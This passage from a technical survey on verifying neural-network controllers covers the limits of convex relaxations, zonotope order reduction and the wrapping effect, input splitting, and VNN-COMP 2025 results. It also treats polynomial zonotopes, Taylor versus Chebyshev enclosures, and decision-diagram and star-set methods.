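Baader and colleagues prove that a more complicated network cannot do better by looking at a small region around a point where $x=y$. They choose the region so that every ReLU either keeps its state throughout it or switches exactly where $x=y$. Within this region, they can replace the whole network with a single-ReLU network without loosening the triangle bounds, and the bounds for the single-ReLU network are already inexact. Affine bounds are never tighter than triangle bounds, so the impossibility also holds for zonotopes.

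The positive results for the triangle relaxation do not carry over to affine arithmetic in the same way. The triangle relaxation can be exact for any convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, such as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Affine arithmetic is exact for this network when $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, but for $x$ in $[-0.9,0.1]$ it gives $[-0.08,0.90]$ instead of the true range $[0,0.9]$.

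Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons together and can bound $\max(x,y)$ exactly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that even the strongest relaxation that treats one layer at a time can give loose bounds. This relaxation computes the smallest convex set around all of a layer's inputs and outputs. For every input set and every error size, they construct a ReLU network for which the resulting bounds are off by at least that much. The ratio between the computed and true widths can also be arbitrarily large. They formalised their proofs in Lean.

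A simplified version of their construction starts with the L-shaped set from before. Let $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the later layers compute

$$|h_1-0.5|+|h_2-0.5|.$$

At least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero, so the true result is never less than 0.5. But both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can occur, and every convex set that contains them also contains their midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$, where the formula gives zero. So no convex method that works layer by layer can prove a lower bound above zero. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error from 0.5 to 500.

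This theorem covers zonotopes, even though their noise symbols appear in every layer. The shared symbols relate distant layers only by chaining together the relations between neighbouring ones. In the example, setting $\varepsilon_1=0$ and both remainder symbols to 1 gives the impossible pair $(0.5,0.5)$.

Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that treat several layers jointly. They separate the two halves of the network with layers that only copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, a relaxation that spans any fixed fraction of the network, short of the whole, still fails. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations have the same limit on absolute error.

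Splitting the inputs can make the bounds exact, but may require many pieces. For a standard network that computes the maximum of $d$ numbers, Mao and colleagues show that splitting at unstable neurons with single-neuron relaxations requires $2^{d-1}$ pieces, or 1,024 for eleven numbers. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splitting for this network. Because relaxing several neurons jointly takes a lot of computation, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does so only for a small set of neurons whose single-neuron bounds appear too loose.

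Mao and colleagues' theorem starts from a given input set and error size, then constructs a network on which the method fails. It therefore doesn't imply a large error for any particular controller. If no neuron has its kink exactly at the current state, every neuron is stable on a sufficiently small set around that state, and the affine bounds on the command are exact apart from rounding. The limits also apply over repeated control steps. With a linear plant and a ReLU controller, fifty control steps are equivalent to one very deep ReLU network, and the convex sets can lose information at every layer.

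## How dimension and time multiply the cost

Each remainder term has its own noise symbol, so affine forms grow longer as a calculation continues. The network in the TORA test has three layers of 100 neurons, so one pass can add as many as 300 symbols, and 20 control steps can add as many as 6,000.

The plant can add even more. TORA's equations contain a sine, which needs a new remainder term each time the program evaluates it. With Euler steps of 0.001 seconds, that happens 1,000 times per control step. In general, a run that starts with $p_0$ symbols has at most

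$$p_0 + K\,(e + N + JP)$$

symbols after $K$ control steps. Here $e$ is the number of new sensor and actuator errors per control step, $N$ is the number of neurons, $J$ is the number of short plant steps per control step, and $P$ is the number of nonlinear operations in each. For TORA, which has four starting symbols and no sensor error, the limit is $4+20\,(0+300+1000)=26{,}004$.

The program stores the coefficients in a generator matrix, with one row per quantity and one column per symbol. For TORA's four state variables, the final matrix has about 104,000 entries, which a laptop can handle easily. A layer of 100 neurons needs 2.6 million entries, and applying the next layer's weights to them takes 260 million multiplications, compared with 10,000 for a single known state.

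Each control step must process all the symbols from earlier steps, so the total work grows with the square of the duration. For TORA, the 20 network passes would take about 5 billion multiplications. Trapiello and colleagues limited the state to 200 symbols, which reduces the total to about 140 million and makes the work grow only in proportion to the duration.

Rump and Kashiwagi point out that a program can delete a symbol without any loss if its coefficient is zero in every quantity still in use. This rarely helps in a control loop, because old coefficients shrink without reaching zero. If the loop halves deviations at every step, a remainder from 20 steps ago has about a millionth of its original size but still takes up a column.

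### Order reduction

Order reduction replaces many generators by fewer while still covering the original set. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, so 200 generators for TORA's four variables give an order of 50. The standard method comes from Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*. To reduce a zonotope in $n$ dimensions to $q$ generators, a program does the following:

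1. It gives each generator $g$ a score, $\|g\|_1-\|g\|_\infty$, which is the sum of the magnitudes of its components minus the largest of them.
2. It keeps the $q-n$ generators with the highest scores.
3. It adds up the magnitudes of the remaining generators, component by component. The sums are the half-widths of a box that contains every combination of those generators.
4. It writes the box as $n$ new generators, one along each axis, with new noise symbols.

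A generator has a low score if it is short or nearly parallel to an axis, because a box can replace it with little excess. The table shows the method for a zonotope in the plane whose five generators must be reduced to four.

| Generator | Sum of magnitudes | Largest magnitude | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 | Kept |
| (−1, 3) | 4 | 3 | 1 | Kept |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Boxed |
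| (0.2, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Boxed |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Boxed |

The three boxed generators have component sums of 0.6 and 1.6, so the new generators are $(0.6,0)$ and $(0,1.6)$. The range of each coordinate stays the same, at ±5.6 for $x$ and ±6.6 for $y$. Boxing loosens the bounds on combinations of the two, such as $x-y$, whose bound grows from ±7.6 to ±8.2. The area of the set grows by 10%.

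An upright box fits poorly when the small generators point in similar diagonal directions. For the generators $(1,1)$, $(0.9,1.1)$ and $(1.1,0.9)$, the original zonotope has an area of 3.2, but the upright box has an area of 36. A box tilted by 45 degrees has an area of 4.8.

Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff compared several ways to find a good tilt for the new box in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (2017). They tested each method on 100 random zonotopes for every combination of dimension and order, as long as it finished in reasonable time. One method tries every set of $n$ existing generators as the box's directions. It gives tight results, but with 200 generators there are 65 million sets to try in four dimensions and 82 billion in six. Principal component analysis uses the main directions of the generators instead, which is fast enough for high dimensions but doesn't give the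 tightest set. The upright box was fast and reliable, and in low dimensions it had on average one to two times the original volume.

In a safety proof, a reduced zonotope must enclose the original set. *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2025) develops reductions that stay inside the original set, for other applications. A verifier that used one of these to simplify its reachable sets would no longer be sound.

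### The wrapping effect and lost dependence

A single reduction may add little, but the control loop then moves the enlarged set, and the next reduction encloses it again. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Rump and Kashiwagi illustrate it with a square rotated by 45 degrees, whose smallest upright box is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. Eight such rotations return the square to where it started, but if the program replaces the set with its smallest upright box after every rotation, the final box is 16 times too wide. In $n$ dimensions, one rotation can widen a side by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

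Waiting longer between reductions can prevent this growth. Suppose a stable loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% per step. Boxing the whole set after every step multiplies its width by $0.9\sqrt2=1.27$ each time, so the bound grows without limit. Boxing it only after every fifth step multiplies the width by $0.9^5\sqrt2=0.84$ over the five steps, so the bound shrinks. A higher limit on the number of symbols lets the program keep generators until the loop has shrunk them.

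Small generators can matter later. Suppose two state variables both equal $\varepsilon_1+0.01\varepsilon_2$, and the program boxes the $\varepsilon_2$ terms. Each variable then gets its own new symbol, so their difference is bounded by ±0.02 instead of zero. If the controller multiplies this difference by 50, it adds ±1 to the bound on the command. Rump and Kashiwagi warn of this danger in general. They also simulated a digital filter for 100 steps and found that its small quadratic terms needed their own symbol.

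Reduction can also separate a sensor's constant bias from its effect on the state. In the earlier example of a machine that overcorrects, the position follows $x'=-0.5x-0.075\beta$ and settles at $-0.05\beta$. Suppose the program then replaces $-0.05\beta$ by $0.05\varepsilon$. The sensor still has the bias $\beta$, so the next position is

$$-0.025\varepsilon-0.075\beta,$$

with a bound of 0.1 metres, twice the true value. After a single reduction, the excess fades over the following steps. If the program reduces $\beta$ at every step, the bound rises to 0.15 metres, as if the bias changed each time. An engineer should therefore exempt bias symbols from reduction, which costs only one column for each.

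The TORA proof succeeded with a limit of 200 symbols, even though a single network pass can add 300. Either few neurons were unstable or most of their remainders were too small to matter.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the input ranges tightens the bounds, but halving each of $n$ ranges gives $2^n$ pieces, and each piece needs its own run. For the four starting ranges of a double pendulum, that is 16 pieces, and halving them all again gives 256. With ten inputs, two rounds of halving give more than a million.

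Splitting works well for starting states and constant biases because each needs splitting only once. But new sensor noise enters at every control step, and halving one noise symbol at each of 50 steps creates $2^{50}$ possible sequences, more than a quadrillion, unless the program merges the pieces along the way.

A program can avoid most of this cost by splitting one input at a time, and only where the proof fails. Trapiello and colleagues use the noise symbols to choose the input. The final state has the form

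$$c+R\varepsilon+G\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains the starting symbols and $\eta$ all the later ones. The influence of a starting symbol is the length of its generator in the final state divided by the length of its generator at the start. The program splits the symbol with the most influence, replacing $\varepsilon_i$ by $0.5+0.5\varepsilon_j$ in one piece and by $-0.5+0.5\varepsilon_k$ in the other. Each split adds only one piece. Order reduction must leave the starting symbols in place, or the program can no longer measure their influence.

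For example, suppose a quantity must stay below 5, and its computed form is

$$3+0.2\varepsilon_1+1.5\varepsilon_2+0.8\eta.$$

The upper bound is 5.5, so the proof fails. If both starting coefficients were 0.5, the influences are 0.4 and 3, so the program splits $\varepsilon_2$. In the lower half, the bound falls to 4.0 even with the old remainder. In the upper half, the form becomes $3.75+0.2\varepsilon_1+0.75\varepsilon_3+0.8\eta$, and the bound is still 5.5 until the program repeats the calculation for the narrower input. If the remainder comes entirely from curvature in $\varepsilon_2$, repeating the calculation reduces the remainder to about 0.2 and the bound to 4.9, and the proof succeeds.

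Trapiello and colleagues use the size of $G$ to judge whether more splitting is worthwhile. If $G$ is already small and the bound still exceeds the limit, the cause is probably the system itself.

The rule for choosing the input can miss an input's influence. For $x^2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, the affine form does not contain the noise symbol of $x$, so the rule would assign $x$ no influence, although $x$ causes the whole remainder.

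In a small test, the rule was close to the best possible choice. A network with five hidden neurons modelled a robot arm with two joints, and the program had to prove an upper limit on one output. For a limit of 1.2, it needed eight splits. Trapiello and colleagues then examined all the other ways to split and found that no sequence of fewer than seven worked, and only 18 of about 55,000 sequences of seven did. For the five limits they tried, the program never needed more than one split above the minimum.

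The same method proved D3, the double pendulum with the widest starting set, after the earlier attempt had failed. The program worked backwards in time, always splitting the piece whose last violation came latest. This avoids using many splits on an early violation when later ones remain. After 19 splits, all 20 pieces satisfied the limits, and the whole calculation took 5.12 seconds. The proof applies to the discrete-time model with Euler steps of 0.05 seconds.

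### Cameras and other high-dimensional sensors

With a camera, the number of inputs is itself a problem. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analyse a taxiing aircraft whose wing camera produces colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values per image. If each value has its own bounded error, the calculation starts with 216,000 noise symbols. Carrying them through one layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs takes over 2 billion multiplications. Halving the range of every input would create 2^216,000 cases, far too many to check.

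Separate bounds on every pixel are also a poor model of how a camera's image changes. They allow patterns that look like random static, which changing daylight would never produce. If the light shifts every pixel by the same amount, up to 0.1, the difference between two neighbouring pixels stays the same, but separate bounds let it change by up to 0.2. The bounds may also be too small, because a slight turn of the camera moves the edges of objects, and a pixel on an edge can change from black to white.

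It is usually better to describe the physical cause. If $\lambda$ is a noise symbol for the brightness of the scene or the angle of the camera, pixel $i$ has the form

$$m_i+b_i\lambda+r_i\eta_i.$$

The shared term $b_i\lambda$ preserves the relationship between pixels, and the remainder $r_i\eta_i$ covers whatever is not linear in $\lambda$. The remainders may be negligible for small changes in brightness, but they can be large for camera movements because of edges in the image.

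*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaRoom, a benchmark with only one physical unknown, a small movement or rotation of an indoor camera. However, the benchmark specifies the resulting images by a lower and an upper bound for each of 5,376 pixel values, which discards the relationship between the pixels. The best tools answered 99 or all 100 of its questions, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

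A generative model of the sensor is a second way to reduce the number of inputs. The image generator for the taxiing aircraft takes four inputs: position, heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variations in the surroundings. Joining it to the controller's image network gives a single network with those four inputs. The designers also reduced the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep this network small.

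ArjomandBigdeli and Bak supplied the 2025 competition with 60 questions about this combined network. Each question is whether the network stays within a given error of a linear model over a small region, the check their continuous-time method needs. Six of the seven tools answered all 60, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. In another benchmark, a generator network produces images of a vehicle at a given distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The generator and estimator together have five inputs and between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Three tools answered all 21 questions about whether the estimate stays close to the given distance.

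These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce a wet runway or glare from a low sun, the real controller could still fail in those conditions. The generator also adds unstable neurons, so the calculation may grow even though it starts with few symbols.

The third option is to bound the error of the state estimate and leave the images out of the control-loop calculation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, first compute how far a bounded change in the image can move the network's estimate. They then pass this bound to a reachability calculation for the plant. If the plant follows $x'=Ax+Bu$ and the controller uses $u=K\hat x$, where the estimate $\hat x$ has an error $e$, then

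$$x'=(A+BK)x+BKe.$$

In affine arithmetic, $e$ needs just one noise symbol per state variable at each step, however many pixels the camera has.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the two halves of the method separately. For the first half, they used a small network that judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. In one version, the output could range from −0.09 to 1.19, and the computed error averaged about 0.1 in either direction, with a maximum of 0.29. The method assumes that the network's estimate is exact when the image has no disturbance, which is rarely true of a trained network. Lin and colleagues used measured error bounds, which do not depend on this assumption.

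### Batched zonotopes in the 2025 competition

In the 2025 competition, the Technical University of Munich's CORA ran zonotopes on graphics processors. It divides a problem into many pieces and processes their zonotopes together in large matrix multiplications. It splits both inputs and neurons, and refines the input set to search for unsafe points, so its results do not come from zonotopes alone. CORA came fourth of the seven tools, and alpha-beta-CROWN won again. The table compares the two tools on five of the benchmarks.

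| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | CORA: proved / disproved | alpha-beta-CROWN: proved / disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 137 / 46 | 139 / 47 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 12 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 100 | 92 / 5 | 94 / 5 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 200 | 0 / 10 | 100 / 29 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 200 | 0 / 5 | 137 / 38 |

CORA nearly matched the winner on networks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, it solved 183 of the 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. As with PyRAT, this success is probably due mostly to splitting.

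CORA did well on MetaRoom, so the number of inputs alone does not explain the failures on other image networks. MetaRoom's input sets are very narrow, so probably few neurons are unstable. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet questions are also harder because the benchmark organisers removed the ones that plain CROWN could prove.

CORA wrongly reported 18 of the 50 questions in SoundnessBench as proved, although every question in that benchmark has a hidden counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition in two ways. The 18 answers earned points under the strict rule, which required a counterexample to reproduce the violation exactly on the competition's computer. They counted as wrong under a tolerance of one millionth, which the organisers introduced because the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. A bug in CORA or rounding errors could explain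 the wrong answers, and either would matter for a safety proof.

The competition tests networks in isolation, and a "proved" answer about one output doesn't provide an affine form for the next control step. The certificates in the table are an exception. They combine the controller, the plant and the invariance condition in one network, so one answer covers unlimited time. CORA answered 11 of these 12 questions and lost points on the other one, while alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 12.

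### Why exact verification is NP-hard

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network satisfies a property is NP-hard. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no algorithm can do it for every network in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems in polynomial time.

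One of those difficult problems is to decide whether true or false values for a set of variables can satisfy a logical formula. A network can represent such a formula with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b).$$

When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is zero if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A second expression makes sure that each input really is 0 or 1:

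$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1).$$

Between 0 and 1, it is zero only at the two ends. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero at once. A verifier that can always decide whether such an input exists can solve any formula of this kind.

Affine arithmetic is consistent with this result because it may return "unknown". One pass through a network takes a predictable amount of work, even if the network encodes a very hard formula. The bounds for such a network are loose, however, and tightening them by splitting may take exponentially many pieces.

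NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular controller is hard to verify. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. CORA, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved them all. PyRAT found a solution in all 50 cases that had one, but proved that no solution existed in only 9 of the other 50. A problem with few inputs can still be hard, because a deep network can extract many binary digits from a single number. The number of neurons that stay unstable after a few splits is usually a better guide to how hard a given controller is to verify than the worst case is.

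## Representations that keep more than linear dependence

Affine arithmetic loses precision because it replaces every curve and kink with a straight line and treats the resulting errors as unrelated unknowns. Polynomial methods also keep squares and products of the noise symbols, which helps most with curvature. Case-based methods handle the two halves of a ReLU separately, which removes the error at the kink. Exact verification is NP-hard, so these gains require storing more terms, checking more cases, or doing a harder calculation whenever the program needs a bound.

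### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope is the set of joint values of several quantities that are polynomials in shared noise symbols. In the definition that Xie and Alanwar use, its points are

$$x = c + \sum_i g_i\,\varepsilon_1^{e_{i1}}\varepsilon_2^{e_{i2}}\cdots\varepsilon_p^{e_{ip}} + \sum_j h_j\,\eta_j,$$

where the exponents are whole numbers and all the symbols lie between −1 and 1. The first sum keeps the curved dependence on the shared symbols. The second is an ordinary zonotope, which holds the remainder terms.

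Sums and products of such polynomials are exact, so the square of $x=\varepsilon_1$ is $\varepsilon_1^2$. If the plant adds this square and the analysis of the network produces it with the opposite sign, the two terms cancel, even though the program computed them separately. Affine arithmetic gives them unrelated remainders, so the bound on the loop can diverge.

Polynomials can also describe curved sets. For the vehicle that drives 10 metres with a heading of $0.5\varepsilon_1$ radians, the standard series for cosine and sine give

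$$10\cos\theta \to 10-1.25\varepsilon_1^2+[0,\,0.027], \qquad 10\sin\theta \to 5\varepsilon_1-0.21\varepsilon_1^3+[-0.003,\,0.003],$$

apart from rounding the coefficients. This set follows the arc to within about 3 centimetres, while the affine rectangle extended 1.2 metres behind it.

A polynomial's range is harder to find than an affine form's. Bounding $\varepsilon_1^2-\varepsilon_1$ one term at a time gives $[0,1]+[-1,1]=[-1,2]$, but the true range is $[-0.25,2]$. Finding the exact range of a polynomial in many symbols is NP-hard in general, so a program usually computes a wider interval or splits the symbols' ranges into smaller pieces.

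The number of terms also grows quickly. A polynomial of degree $D$ in $p$ symbols can have $\binom{p+D}{D}$ terms. Four symbols give 35 terms at degree 3, but 200 symbols give 20,301 terms at degree 2 and nearly 1.4 million at degree 3. The degree doubles each time the program applies a quadratic, so five network layers would raise it to 32. Programs therefore set a maximum degree, keep powers of only a few important symbols, and cover the rest with remainder terms.

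### A quadratic enclosure of ReLU

No polynomial zonotope can represent ReLU exactly over inputs on both sides of its kink. Suppose polynomials $p$ and $q$ gave the input and output. On the graph of ReLU, either $q=0$ or $q=p$, so $q(q-p)$ would be zero for all values of the symbols. A product of two polynomials is zero everywhere only if one of the factors is, so the set would lie entirely on the flat half of the graph or entirely on the sloped half.

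A quadratic can still fit the kink better than a line. For an input $z$ between −1 and 2, the best one is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\to\; 0.25z^2+0.5z+0.125+0.125\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

Its remainder coefficient is the largest difference between the quadratic and ReLU, which occurs at four points:

| $z$ | ReLU | Quadratic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
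| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.125 | −0.125 |

The differences are equal in size and alternate in sign, so by a theorem of Chebyshev, no other quadratic has a smaller maximum error. The linear rule gives a remainder of $2/(2\times3)=1/3$ on the same interval, so the quadratic's remainder is 3/8 as large.

The same construction works for any lower bound $l<0$ and upper bound $u>0$ where neither $|l|$ nor $u$ is more than twice the other. If $|l|\le u\le 2|l|$, the quadratic is

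$$\frac{z^2}{2u}+\frac{z}{2}+\frac{u}{16},$$

with remainder coefficient $u/16$. If $u<|l|$, the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ swaps the two sides. Dividing $u/16$ by the linear remainder gives $(1+u/|l|)/8$. This ratio rises from 1/4 when the kink is in the middle of the interval to 3/8 when one side is twice as long as the other.

The advantage shrinks outside these conditions. When $t=u/|l|$ exceeds 2, the best quadratic's remainder is $t(t+1)/(t+2)^2$ times the linear remainder, or 56% of it at $t=4$ and 76% at $t=10$. The quadratic enclosure can also exceed ReLU's maximum. On $[-1,2]$ it reaches 2.25, while ReLU reaches only 2, so an ordinary interval is worth tracking as well.

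The smaller remainder can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the earlier loop with the plant $x'=1.2x+u$, the controller computed

$$u=-0.3\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big),$$

and the affine bound grew by 5% per step from every starting width. With the quadratic enclosures, the two $x^2$ terms cancel and each ReLU leaves a remainder of $r/16$. The new bound is $0.9r+0.0375r=0.9375r$, so it now shrinks, to about 4% of its starting width after 50 steps.

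The quadratics also remove the overestimate in the example where the plant adds $x^2$ and the network subtracts $|x|$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. The quadratic approximations of the two ReLUs that compute $|x|$ add up to $x^2+0.125$, with a total remainder of ±0.125. Subtracting this from $x^2$ gives the exact range, $[-0.25,0]$, whereas affine arithmetic gave $[-1,1]$.

Trapiello and colleagues extend their symbolic zonotopes to polynomials in this way and call the result symbolic polynotopes. These are more precise but require more computation.

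### Taylor models

A Taylor model also keeps higher powers, but only of the initial uncertainties, and it collects all the errors in one interval. It suits differential equations well because a program can expand the solution in both time and the starting values. According to Xie and Alanwar, the tools Flow\*, CAPD and JuliaReach compute reachable sets this way.

The error interval has the same dependency problem as ordinary interval arithmetic. For example, in the loop $x'=1.2x+u$ with $u=-0.7x$, $x$ can be written as a polynomial $p$ plus an error interval of half-width $e$. One step turns the polynomial into $1.2p-0.7p=0.5p$, but the half-width becomes $1.2e+0.7e=1.9e$. After ten steps, an initial half-width of 0.001 has grown to about 0.61, although the loop itself would have reduced an error of that size to about 0.000001.

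Taylor-model tools have several ways to prevent this. One is shrink wrapping, which slightly enlarges the polynomial's coefficients until its range also covers the error interval, so the error can take part in later cancellations. Another is to give important errors their own symbols, as affine arithmetic does, but this brings back the problem of too many symbols.

Networks can also be a problem for Taylor models. Trapiello and colleagues convert a network with smooth activations into an equivalent system of differential equations, which a Taylor-model tool then analyses together with the plant. This preserves the dependence between the network and the plant, but the number of state variables grows with the number of neurons, and the method does not work for ReLU.

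### Chebyshev expansions over the whole set

A Taylor expansion matches a function and its derivatives at a single point, but verification requires a polynomial that is accurate over a whole set. Xie and Alanwar proved how much this difference matters for functions with singularities in the complex plane. The sigmoid gate $\sigma(x/\tau)$ is smooth on the real line but becomes infinite at $\pm i\pi\tau$. If $d$ is the distance from the centre of the interval to the nearest such point, the Taylor series about the centre converges only within $d$ of it. If the interval's half-width exceeds $d$, the error eventually grows without limit as the degree increases.

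The limit applies when the error must stay below a fixed small tolerance. A low-degree Taylor polynomial can still enclose the gate over a wider interval, but with a large remainder.

A Chebyshev expansion fits the polynomial at points spread across the whole interval, with more of them near the ends. For a half-width $w$ and a singularity directly above the centre, its error shrinks roughly like $\rho^{-N}$ as the degree $N$ increases, where

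$$\rho = \frac{d}{w}+\sqrt{1+\frac{d^2}{w^2}}.$$

This number is greater than 1 for every width, so a high enough degree always reaches the tolerance. For wide sets, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. The minimax line in affine arithmetic is a degree-one example of the same idea.

The gate $\sigma(x)$ on $[-4,4]$ shows the difference. Its nearest singularities are at a distance of $\pi$, less than the half-width of 4.

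| Degree | Largest Taylor error | Largest Chebyshev error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 0.00044 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

At the ends of the interval, the Taylor terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have magnitudes of 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60, so each additional term increases the approximation error there. The gate's output varies by less than 1 over the whole interval.

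Xie and Alanwar also measured the largest half-width at which each method kept its error below one millionth. At degree 32, it was about 2.1 for Taylor, within 2% of their formula's prediction, and about 5.1 for Chebyshev.

#### Results in closed loops

The gains were much smaller in complete control loops. The table gives the largest starting width that the Chebyshev method could handle, divided by the largest that the Taylor method could handle. Both methods used degree 4 and were otherwise identical.

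| System | Ratio of starting widths |
|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid or tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with damping $1/(1+x^2)$ | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with gated damping | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control with a tanh network | 1.05 |
| Satellite orbit | 1.02 |
| Polynomial plants | 1.00 |

The gain was modest, but it changed two verdicts from "unknown" to "proven". Both oscillators had to keep their two state variables within ±3.2 for 100 steps and bring them within ±0.5 by the end. For starting sets too large for the Taylor method but within the Chebyshev method's limit, the Taylor bounds diverged at step 17 for the first oscillator and step 21 for the gated one. The Chebyshev method proved both requirements for both oscillators.

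Changing from a Taylor to a Chebyshev basis cannot help when the plant is polynomial, because the program then needs no approximation and both methods return the same sets. For sine, cosine and the exponential function, which have no singularities, the change reduces width by at most a factor of two. ReLU has a kink instead of a distant singularity, and on single ReLU layers Chebyshev did slightly worse than Taylor, with a ratio of 0.85 to 0.89.

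Even for suitable functions, the choice of method matters only when the starting set is large. The two methods agreed to eight digits on the competition problems that Xie and Alanwar ran with the published starting sets. For TORA with the sigmoid network, both followed the true set closely until the starting set was about 46 times as wide as in the benchmark. Their program also puts the remainders in a box at every step, and the resulting wrapping effect limits both methods.

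Some of the first results overstated the Chebyshev method's advantage because the Taylor method's remainders were looser than necessary. When Xie and Alanwar tightened them, the closed-loop ratios fell from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22. Splitting the starting set is a reasonable alternative, since it let the Taylor method match the Chebyshev method with 1.4 to 3 times as many runs. All these proofs are for discrete-time models and would need an extra error bound to cover the system's continuous motion.

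### Decision diagrams of affine forms

Higher-degree polynomials reduce the error at a ReLU's kink but never remove it. Splitting the calculation at the kink does. An affine arithmetic decision diagram is a tree with a condition at each branching point and an affine form at each end point, or leaf. Radojicic, Grimm and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small example. A program starts with $b=3+\varepsilon_1$, adds 10 if $b$ is greater than 3, and subtracts 10 otherwise. The result is

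$$13+\varepsilon_1 \;\text{ if } \varepsilon_1>0, \qquad -7+\varepsilon_1 \;\text{ if } \varepsilon_1\le 0.$$

A single affine form would be $3+\varepsilon_1+10\varepsilon_2$, with the range $[-8,14]$, whereas the diagram rules out values between −7 and 13. To find the range at a leaf, the program must include the conditions on the path to it. Without them, the first leaf would have the range $[12,14]$ instead of $[13,14]$. With several symbols, this calculation requires linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. A condition can also test a yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a component has failed.

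ReLU works in the same way: if $z\ge0$, the leaf keeps the affine form of $z$, and if $z<0$, its value is zero. The method needs no remainder terms for ReLU, and it can prove results that are impossible for any convex method that works layer by layer. One example is the earlier formula

$$|h_1-0.5|+|h_2-0.5|, \qquad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

with $x$ between −1 and 1, for which those methods cannot prove any lower bound above zero. The branches cut the range of $x$ at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In each of the four pieces, the calculation is linear and gives the exact range $[0.5,1]$.

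The four pieces also show why the worst case is usually too pessimistic. The formula contains six ReLUs, so there are $2^6=64$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but only four can occur. The program can find the impossible combinations by solving linear programs, and then deletes them.

The number of possible cases can still be large. A layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs divides its input space into at most

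$$\binom{n}{0}+\binom{n}{1}+\dots+\binom{n}{d}$$

regions. For 25 neurons and four inputs, that is 15,276, compared with $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, combinations of neurons. Each region can lead to a different command, so two control steps could produce up to 233 million cases. A small starting set meets far fewer regions.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues proved slightly more iris classifications correct with decision diagrams than with zonotopes. The decision diagrams also took less time, at 0.18 seconds for the iris network and 0.44 seconds for the digit network. However, the two programs are written in different languages, so the times are weak evidence of which method is faster. Each network had ten or fewer hidden neurons. The gain errors still needed remainder terms.

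### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

Cutting a zonotope at $z=0$ usually leaves two pieces that are not zonotopes, because neither is symmetric. A star set can describe these pieces because it adds linear inequalities to the noise symbols:

$$\{\,c+G\varepsilon \;:\; P\varepsilon\le q\,\}.$$

To compute a ReLU exactly, the program makes two copies of the star set. It adds the inequality $z\ge0$ to the first copy. In the second, it adds $z\le0$ and sets the neuron's output to zero. These are the same cases as in a decision diagram, stored as a list of sets. The verification tool NNV uses star sets for ReLU controllers.

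A constrained zonotope restricts its symbols with linear equations instead of inequalities. An extra symbol can turn an inequality into an equation, so either kind of constraint can describe any bounded convex set with flat sides.

Such constraints are useful for sensor errors too. The earlier model of slow drift allowed the bias to reach 0.15 metres after fifty steps, even if the manufacturer guaranteed a limit of 0.05. A constrained zonotope can include the guarantee by adding the equation

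$$0.05\beta+0.002(\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)=0.05\,\sigma_k$$

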